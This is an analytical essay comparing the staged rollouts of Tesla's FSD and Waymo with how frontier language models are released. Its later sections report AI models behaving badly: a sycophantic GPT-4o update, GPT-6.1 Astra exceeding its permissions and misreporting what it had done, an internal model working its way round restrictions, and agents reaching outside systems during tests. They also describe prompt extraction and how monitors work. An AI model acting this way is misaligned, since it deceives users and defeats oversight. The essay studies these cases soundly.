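NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Cybercab on the day its commercial service began. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, many of which assume that a car has a driver. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers the technical data Tesla relied on and the extent to which it certified the car by deciding that some standards did not apply. Because the inquiry concerns the vehicle's certification, its outcome will provide little evidence about the driving software, but it could determine how quickly Tesla can expand.

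The other review concerns the driving. On 23 September NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition.

Three videos are weak evidence that the fault is widespread, but supervised driving would probably not reveal it. The software learned by imitating people, many of whom speed, and a customer content to go a little too fast has no reason to intervene. More supervised miles would then give the software more examples of speeding.

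### A prediction from 2024

In the spring of 2024, more than a year before the launch, Timothy B. Lee predicted in Understanding AI that Tesla would realize that "safety requires a Waymo-style incremental rollout". He expected the company to open one metropolitan area at a time, with remote operators, and said that hiring them would be the sign that Tesla was serious.

Lee was right about nearly all of this. Tesla limited its robotaxis to a set zone, put employees in the cars, hired remote staff, avoided highways and added cities one by one. He also expected the cars to block ambulances or ignore police officers at fires and accidents. The crash reports can't show whether this happened, since a robotaxi can hold up a fire engine without hitting anything.

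Several of his reasons for opening city by city had nothing to do with how well the software drives. Somebody has to change flat tyres, and a company needs time to train local firefighters and meet officials. Those needs would slow a robotaxi service even if its software never made a mistake, so opening city by city is poor evidence that supervised miles taught too little. The seven months with an employee in every car, the filming of the zone and the remote drivers are better evidence, because software that could already drive alone would have needed them less.

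### Whether supervised miles explain Tesla's speed

Tesla's supporters can point out that it expanded faster than Waymo did. Waymo took about three years to get from public driverless rides near Phoenix to paid ones in San Francisco, while Tesla went from its first ride without a monitor to six cities in about nine months. The former employees who spoke to Reuters seem to have been too pessimistic. They said Tesla could not prepare whole regions as it had prepared Austin, and four of them thought safe expansion could take years. Within six months of the Reuters article, Tesla's registered fleet in Texas had grown more than thirtyfold from 42 cars in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026).

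Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's robotaxis reached 10 million in about a year and a half. This popular comparison exaggerates the difference because Waymo drove most of those early miles as tests, with safety drivers. Tesla did its equivalent testing in customers' cars, over billions of miles that the robotaxi total leaves out.

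Supervised data probably explains some of the speed. A network trained on driving from all over North America should need less help in a new city than one trained only in Austin. Tesla also had other advantages. It builds its own cars and sells the Cybercab for $29,990. It chose Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than most states. It started after Waymo had spent years learning how to run such a service, and it had better neural networks than anyone had in 2020.

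Tesla could make these explanations much easier to tell apart by publishing, for each city, the hours of labeling before launch and the number of remote interventions per thousand miles. If supervised miles taught the software to drive in unfamiliar places, both should be much lower in Tampa than in Austin. For now, the supervised miles seem to have given Tesla a good start, but they still left it with most of the stages of Waymo's gated rollout to go through.

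### Musk's mileage thresholds

Musk has also treated the supervised mileage total as a threshold in itself. He once indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough for safe unsupervised driving. In January 2026, after Tesla had missed its 2025 deadline, he raised the figure to about 10 billion, as Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) recounts. FSD passed 10 billion miles in May, when the fleet was adding roughly 29 million miles a day. Customers still had to watch the road in late November, when the total had reached 18 billion.

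Tesla took the monitors out of some Austin cars in January, before FSD had driven 10 billion miles, and kept the driver in customers' cars after FSD passed that threshold. Neither decision followed the threshold, but both were sensible. A useful threshold would limit how often the software may make a dangerous mistake, however many miles it has driven.

Cybercab buyers may be the first customers to own a Tesla that drives unsupervised. In November Tesla began inviting selected people to buy one, with a compulsory $299 monthly subscription and deliveries planned for December. These cars will go to the five Texas cities where Tesla already runs robotaxis, so their owners will also start inside a zone that Tesla chose. Musk has also claimed that owners' existing Teslas could soon join the robotaxi fleet.

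## Whether learning on public roads justified its risks

People who want self-driving cars on the road early point out that delay also leads to deaths. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by the Waymo employees Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, about 108 a day, and argues that such losses keep mounting for as long as a useful safety technology stays off the road.

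### RAND's case for early release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to measure the cost of waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that admits self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with stricter ones that wait for 75 or 90 per cent. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

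| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against the average human | 10 per cent better | about 90 per cent better |
| Cars become about 90 per cent safer | 2035 | by 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80 per cent of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release also saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term in any scenario.

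Part of the argument is that cars improve faster when more people use them. RAND explains that the model can't test this because its users have to supply the rate of improvement. In the example, faster learning accounts for at most five of the 20 years of delay, since the cars sold early become 90 per cent safer in 2035 and those held back do so by 2040. For the rest of the delay, people can't buy a car that already drives better than they do.

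The argument therefore depends mainly on the cars being safer than people from the start. At the 2024 rate, 100 billion miles of human driving would involve about 1,200 deaths. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would prevent 120 of those deaths, while cars that are 10 per cent more dangerous would add 120, which only later improvement could offset.

Kalra said in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that early self-driving cars are like new human drivers, whom we let onto the road with "a fairly low threshold of performance" because they need practice to become good. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, explains that the comparison is risky because young drivers are a small share of traffic and mature within a few years, while a fleet that drove like an 18-year-old could come to dominate a city's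 roads and might not improve for a long time.

Kalra did not think self-driving cars should go on sale the moment they beat the average driver. She worried that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless car. It said this did not influence the report.

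### Whether the early cars were already safer

RAND's scenarios concern cars that drive themselves. For Tesla, the fair comparison is between a driver with FSD and the same driver without it, but no good public one seems to exist for the beta's first three years. Koopman told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that systems that need a supervising driver are a convenience and do not make cars safer.

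Tesla's own figures for the first half of 2024 don't contradict him on busier town streets, where cars using FSD had somewhat more major collisions per mile than cars driven by hand. The difference could be due to chance, but the figures show no sign of the 10 per cent improvement that RAND's argument requires. By 2025 cars using FSD had about half as many major collisions as other Teslas on similar roads. Tesla had probably achieved the required improvement by then, unless owners were doing most of the dangerous driving by hand.

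When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, its cars had driven too few miles for crash data to prove they were safer than human drivers. Waymo relied on its safety case instead, which the later record supported by a wide margin. The 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes falls between RAND's two stricter thresholds. Although that figure averages many versions of the software, and the first may have been much worse, by RAND's reasoning Waymo may have waited too long.

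### What only active use could teach Tesla

Tesla could collect rare scenes and examples of good driving while its customers drove by hand. But it needed them to use the driving software to learn where a car ends up after several small errors in a row and how drivers react to the software's mistakes.

To record how small errors compound, someone has to supervise the software while it drives, but that person doesn't have to be a customer. Suppose a paid test driver covers 160 miles a day on 250 days a year, or 40,000 miles, and costs $100,000 a year including the car. On those assumptions, Tesla would have needed this many employees to match its customers' FSD mileage:

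| Year | FSD miles | Test drivers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 million | 150 | $15 million |
| 2022 | 80 million | 2,000 | $200 million |
| 2023 | 670 million | 17,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion | 106,000 | $10.6 billion |

Tesla could have afforded to employ test drivers for the first two years of the beta, but it used customers who had paid for the software. A small test fleet would have found plenty of errors to fix in that period. If the software made a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, 150 drivers covering 40,000 miles each would have encountered 6,000 of them in a year.

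By 2025 Tesla could no longer realistically replace its customers with employees as testers. If dangerous errors occurred once in 100,000 miles, 2,000 test drivers would encounter about 800 a year, while customers would encounter more than 42,000, on a much wider range of roads. The case for learning from customers therefore gets stronger as the software improves. But customers are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, so Tesla needed good evidence about how attentive they were before relying on them so heavily.

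Tesla did not need a public beta to learn that drivers' attention lapses. Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* cites simulator studies in which distracted people took as long as 40 seconds to regain full control of a car. It also describes the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a truck in Florida in May 2016 while on Autopilot. Brown had used Autopilot for about 37 minutes, with his hands off the wheel nearly all that time. Investigators calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck. Tesla knew all this more than three years before it released FSD Beta.

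A large public beta can show how drivers' attention changes over months of ordinary commuting, which is hard to study in a simulator. But none of the studies on Tesla's European dashboard measures this, and the information would be useful mainly for a product that keeps a human driver. For the first two years, then, customers and the people around them seem to have taken a risk that mostly saved Tesla money, though the later years are easier to defend.

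### What Waymo's caution cost

Waymo paid for its own test miles. Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of Other Bets, a division that also sells internet access. According to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), Other Bets lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. If the whole loss were Waymo's, the company would have lost roughly $300 a ride.

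Most of that is probably not due to caution, since Waymo is buying cars and opening cities, which a less careful company would also have to pay for. Caution is expensive mainly because it delays income. The project began in 2009, took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the general public, and had reached only 15 cities by the autumn of 2026. Waymo could wait that long because of its parent, which made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in that quarter alone. Waymo also raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. A start-up without such backing would probably have run out of money or removed its safety drivers sooner.

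The delay may also have led to preventable injuries. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If they had driven ten times as far with the same record, they would have prevented about 7,600 more such crashes. The effect on deaths would have been small. Even a perfect fleet could have prevented at most about 29, the number human drivers would have had over those extra miles at the national rate. RAND's numbers are much larger because they cover decades in which most Americans gradually switch to the new cars.

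The estimate also assumes that Waymo could have expanded faster without making its cars more dangerous. Waymo's release process missed the school-bus fault of August 2025 even at the company's actual pace of expansion, and a fleet ten times as large would have passed many more stopped buses before Waymo fixed the fault.

Some doctors think the evidence already justifies moving faster. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports on an open letter organized by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol, which 18 other clinicians initially signed. The doctors cite a study of 56.7 million driverless miles that found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo employees wrote that study, and the doctors want federal rules that would make every company publish comparable data. They also object to efforts in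 New York, Massachusetts and elsewhere to block robotaxis, which are a source of delay separate from Waymo's own gates.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an article in which Slotkin compares driverless cars to a treatment that works so well in a trial that doctors stop the trial early and give it to everyone. The comparison works fairly well for the streets where Waymo has a long record. But Waymo keeps changing its software and taking it to new places, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Doctors would want more evidence if a manufacturer changed a drug's formula every few months.

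### People who never agreed to the risk

Tesla owners who use FSD have agreed to supervise it, and Waymo passengers have chosen to ride, but pedestrians near either car have not agreed to take part. Investigators have linked FSD to two early deaths, and both victims were outside the Tesla.

Airbags are a useful but imperfect precedent for supporters of early release. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017, while deploying airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009. Manufacturers improved the design after airbags were on the road, and few people would now say that manufacturers should have waited. But an airbag endangers the occupants it is meant to protect, while a self-driving car can endanger someone who gains nothing from the ride.

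Ordinary drivers also put pedestrians at risk without their consent, so nobody has a special complaint against a self-driving car if it is no more dangerous to them than the car it replaces. Waymo can use this defence, since its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark. Tesla has a weaker case because it publishes no separate rate for pedestrians and its definition of a major collision can exclude a fatal one.

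Koopman argues that reducing total deaths is not enough. He imagines a city where wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk, while pedestrians face three times as much as today. Fewer people die overall, but those who can't afford the ride are worse off. He would therefore also require that no identifiable group faces substantially more risk, and that the cars obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to. By this standard, Waymo's school-bus violations count against the company even though nobody was hurt.

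Requiring individual consent would be unworkable, because a company can't identify everyone who might cross the road in front of its cars, and each of those people would have a veto however large the benefit to everyone else. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel gives both reasons in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and adapts the ethics of medical research into 16 conditions. One replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, and others stop the majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit.

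| Some of van de Poel's conditions | Tesla's FSD | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways to learn first | paid drivers could have done the early testing | years of safety drivers, closed courses and simulation |
| Scale up deliberately | by driving score until November 2022, then to any North American buyer | by city, type of road and group of riders |
| Democratic approval | required in Europe; largely avoided in America | state permits in California; fewer restrictions in Texas and Florida |
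| Let those affected influence the experiment | owners can send comments; pedestrians have no comparable channel | Austin's schools asked for a pause during bus hours, and Waymo refused |
| Let them withdraw | owners can switch it off; pedestrians can't | riders can stay out; pedestrians can't |

Waymo does better than Tesla on most of these conditions, but it failed badly in Austin. The school district there represented the children most exposed to the fault and asked only for a limited restriction. Tesla comes closest to meeting the framework in Europe, where it had to present evidence before customers could use the software.

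### Who learns and who pays

Stilgoe objects to the "privatization of learning", in which society takes part in the experiment but the company keeps most of the results. After Brown's death, investigators could tell from Tesla's data that the car had not detected the truck, but not why. Tesla's report to California for 2016 covered four test cars that had driven 550 miles, while the company claimed that its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot. Stilgoe contrasts this with aviation, where investigators share the lessons of each accident across the industry.

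In 2016, Musk told critics to "do the bloody math". He claimed that Autopilot, if everyone had it, would have saved about half of the more than one million people killed on the world's roads each year. Stilgoe replies that counting deaths leaves out fairness, trust and whether people have any control over the risk. That is true, but the number of deaths still matters a great deal. Musk's estimate was not credible, because Tesla had designed Autopilot mainly for highways and it could not make turns at junctions.

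If Waymo had to share everything it learned, however, its competitors would get for free what it spent billions to find out, and the next company would have less reason to be careful. A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems by requiring companies to share only recordings of crashes and near-misses, which other engineers could use as tests. Companies could keep their software and training methods to themselves.

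Liability is divided the same way. When a driverless Waymo injures someone, there is no driver to blame, so the claim goes to the company that designed the software and can correct it. Tesla tells FSD owners that they remain responsible, so an owner may be held liable for the software's mistake while Tesla uses the recording to improve its product. Stilgoe cites the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails.

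Owners deserve some of the blame. The driver who killed a motorcyclist near Seattle in 2024 had been looking at his phone. But the NTSB concluded after Brown's crash that Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla has appealed the Florida verdict over another Autopilot crash, but the verdict shows that warning the driver does not always protect the company. Tesla could accept more of the risk by paying third parties injured while FSD was driving, then recovering the money from owners who had plainly stopped watching.

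## How frontier language models are released and what use teaches their developers

Language model developers also release imperfect software to the public and improve it with what they learn from its use. A language model is a neural network that writes text in response to a request. Newer ones can also work as agents, searching the web, running programs and changing files to complete a task. Developers call the most capable ones frontier models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its method as iterative deployment, in which it releases successive systems and learns from the use of each how to make the next one safer. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, became more selective about who gets their strongest models.

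### The stages of a release

Testing starts inside the company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes checking a new ChatGPT model with test questions on subjects such as maths and coding, safety tests, and long conversations with experienced staff, who call these conversations "vibe checks". Employees may also use the model in their daily work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy document from 18 November 2026, treats this internal use as a separate stage. According to a summary in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can give a model access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and code, so it could do damage before any customer has it.

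Companies often give outside testers access to a model while still developing it. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that they came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages and tested different versions over several months. The outside testers of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, included the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

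The company then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI therefore judges its own evidence, as Waymo does.

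A limited release can go to selected organizations or to a small share of ordinary users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old one. If the results look good, it opens the model to everyone or to all paying customers, and monitors what happens. If something goes wrong, it can restore the previous version because the model runs on the company's servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define the network, can't take them back and usually can't see how people use them.

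### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI's first well-known staged release was of the weights for GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text. In February 2019 it published a small version and held back the full model because it worried about malicious uses. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. OpenAI could not recall weights once it had published them, so it had to consider the risks of each version before releasing it.

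OpenAI reversed that order in November 2022 when it opened ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview", with almost no restriction on who could use it. But the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could see conversations, collect ratings and replace the software.

OpenAI explained the change of approach in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. It used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, today's weaker systems could teach it little about the dangerous one, and it made sense to treat them with more caution than they seemed to need. It now expects steady progress, with each system similar enough to the next to provide useful lessons. Deployment would then help safety by teaching the developer about misuse and faults and giving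 society time to adapt. OpenAI had earlier said that everyone affected by the technology should have a significant say in how it develops, and that people can contribute more once they have used it.

Part of this argument is statistical. Suppose testers run 10,000 conversations and find no serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, up to 150,000 of those conversations could involve a serious failure. No practical test would find all the faults that so many users will run into.

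The argument is weaker if a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. OpenAI concedes that what it learned from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The first serious misuse of a new capability could also do harm that outweighs the value of what the developer learns from it.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the company's account of its own history. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and argued that its caution was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He seems right about this. Fortune (2025) reports that his larger worry was that the new account favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The disagreement is about who has to prove what before a release. The term "iterative deployment"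 doesn't specify this, since a company could use it to describe opening a model to 100 approved testers or to the whole world.

OpenAI's more recent wording is narrower. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that testing before release must go together with "close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back". Its example of successful iterative deployment is a model that only OpenAI employees had used.

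### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a detailed account of what it had missed, so the case is unusually well documented.

The flattery came partly from training. OpenAI scores the model's responses using several reward signals, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had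 been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. Its test results were good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

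The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it in effect measured user approval, which OpenAI had also used in part to train the model. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test as well. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but they were valuable because they did not depend on user approval.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
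| Friday 25 April | the update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and, late that night, changes its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The rollback was complete about five days after the first users received the update and four days after everyone had it. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was also monitoring early use that weekend, so it may have noticed the problem without the complaints. Five days is quick for a fault in software this widely used, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Even if each person opened it only once a week, that would average about 70 million people a day.

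Outsiders could see the behaviour but had little chance of finding its cause. Fortune (2025) describes a hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the rollback and compared them for changes that might explain the flattery. OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to training rewards, which the instructions would not have revealed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the behaviour plainly contradicted OpenAI's published rules for its models, which have a section against sycophancy. OpenAI therefore knew about this kind of fault and had written a rule against it, but had not made following the rule a condition of release.

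OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative. It also proposed an extra stage in which volunteers would try some models before release. OpenAI also learned that far more of its users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. A test set written in 2024 could hardly have reflected that change. This is a good example of what developers can learn from iterative deployment, though OpenAI could have learned it just as well from the previous version of GPT-4o.

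### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) attributes this to the model's ability to find security flaws in software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organizations had access. They included government agencies, financial institutions and major software providers, which could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did.

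In June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. The US government was not satisfied and restricted access to both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers, smaller programs that detect and block forbidden requests. Access to Mythos 5 returned later, for fewer users than before.

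Anthropic kept this division in November. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* explains that the two new models share an underlying design but differ in their safety restrictions. The public can use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to organizations that Anthropic has verified for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate requests about 55 per cent less often than its predecessor. Wide use is good for finding such errors because people complain when a safeguard stops their work, but people who get past a safeguard have good reason not to report it.

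OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

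The rest of the release was staged only briefly. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra went to "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September. A day later, according to Notebookcheck, Plus subscribers had access in OpenAI's coding and work tools, but not in ordinary chat. A day is long enough to discover that the servers can't cope, but too short to learn much about misuse or bad advice. The flattery in GPT-4o took about two days to become clear with everybody using it. Most of the safety evidence for Astra had to come from tests before 3 September, and the first organizations can have added very little.

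In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation suggests why OpenAI needs its other safeguards, which include classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts.

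The evidence on whether Astra stays within its instructions is mixed. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the systems around it instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran its own simulations and found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks. Both results can be correct, because the two sets of tests gave the models different tasks. A developer that had run only one set would have misjudged how far to trust the result.

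OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but in late September it announced that it would not do so because the model had not met its standard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes two main faults. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model that persists when a task gets difficult is more useful but also more likely to persist past a limit.

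This decision suggests that OpenAI's gate had improved since April 2025, when the company let favourable ratings outweigh a vague worry about behaviour. This time it stopped a model because of bad behaviour in tests, even though the model had improved in other ways and the company's annual developer conference was close. The second fault would also have been hard to correct after release, since a user who gets a false report of what the model did may have no reason to complain. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later.

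### A model that only employees used

OpenAI gave a limited number of employees monitored access to an unreleased model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. It withdrew access after finding that the model's persistence led it to look for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. Existing tests had missed this behavior because they were written for shorter tasks.

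The old safeguards checked one action at a time, and a model can reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI made several changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which earlier training had not done well enough.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.
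- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the changes by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

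This is a convincing example of limited deployment working as intended. The model had few users, all of them OpenAI employees, and the company could withdraw it from all of them. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the kind of failure that had prompted them, and a model that finds unexpected ways around a restriction may well find a new one. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat a bad action when the situation is replayed, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

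Later incidents also happened before release, when agents from more than one developer reached outside systems during tests or training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged in August that developing and testing models internally carries growing risks. After one such incident in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. By late October, when Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had resumed training without internet access.

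OpenAI also found that it needed to stop a model faster. In the September incident, its monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone still has to decide to give the order, and making that decision may have accounted for much of the delay. The company now asks for safety cases during training and accepts that they will slow its releases.

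Some models may never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models internal or no longer training stronger ones. Neither company has announced a general halt, and both kept releasing other models in November. Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse, though Anthropic points out that it does not remove the risks. It would also give up half of OpenAI's original argument, since people can't adapt to a system they have never seen.

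### What developers can see

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record conversations, ratings, how often people come back, and which accounts repeatedly ask for prohibited help. With an agent, the record also includes tool calls, which are the commands the model uses to search, run programs or edit files. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra checks the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and stops work that looks unauthorized. Contracts and privacy settings can limit what a developer keeps or lets its staff read.

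Developers use much of this material in further testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test for false statements based on cases users had flagged, and a forecast of misbehaviour based on a simulation of employees' coding work.

What the developer usually can't see is what happened next.

| Use | What the record can contain | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about medicine, money or a relationship | the question, the answer and perhaps a rating | whether the person followed the advice, and how it turned out |
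| Writing a program | the code, and test results if the model ran it | whether a flaw caused trouble months later |
| A refused request for help with an attack | the request and the account's history | whether the person got help elsewhere |
| An agent's task | each command and its immediate result | effects on people and systems outside the task |

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he should stop taking a prescribed drug, and the model tells him to trust his instincts. He gives the answer a thumbs-up and closes the window. The developer's record is the same whether he then stops taking the drug, ignores the advice or asks his doctor. If he becomes seriously ill, the developer may hear about it from a journalist or a lawyer, or not at all.

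OpenAI could therefore say when it had withdrawn the flattering model, but its account includes no estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice. A count of harmful answers would have been easier to produce, but it would not have measured how much harm those answers caused. Surveys of users, or studies that follow volunteers for some weeks after they ask for advice, could provide some of the missing information if the volunteers agreed to share what they did.

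Agents reduce the problem somewhat, because the developer can record more of the outcome. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the log contains the command. But if the user asked for the deletion and only later found out that a colleague needed the files, the log may look like a success.

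## Which rollout the release of language models resembles

Chat assistants, restricted models and agents reach people in different ways, so no single comparison with Tesla or Waymo fits them all. The table compares them with the two driving services. The last column covers agents that work for long periods without anyone checking each step.

| | FSD (Supervised) | Waymo | Chat assistant | Restricted model | Agent with little checking |
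|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | any buyer where regulators allow it | the public in 15 cities | almost anyone | approved organizations | employees, developers, subscribers |
| Who catches errors | the driver, within seconds | software in the car, and remote staff if it asks | the user, if able | expert users and classifiers | automated monitors, and the user later |
| What limits the tasks | very little | approved areas and road types | refusals and classifiers | looser refusals and classifiers | its tools and permissions |
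| Does the developer see the outcome? | crashes, but not what the software would have done uncorrected | yes, on the road | seldom | if the customer reports it | immediate results only |
| Exposure and human benchmark | miles, with a disputed benchmark | miles, with a local benchmark | messages, with no benchmark | no agreed measure | hours or tasks, with no agreed benchmark |
| How fast can the company withdraw it? | as fast as it can update the cars | overnight | in about a day, if it runs on company servers | at once, by closing accounts | in minutes, but the effects remain |
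| Who is liable? | usually the driver | the company | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |

### Chat assistants and supervised driving

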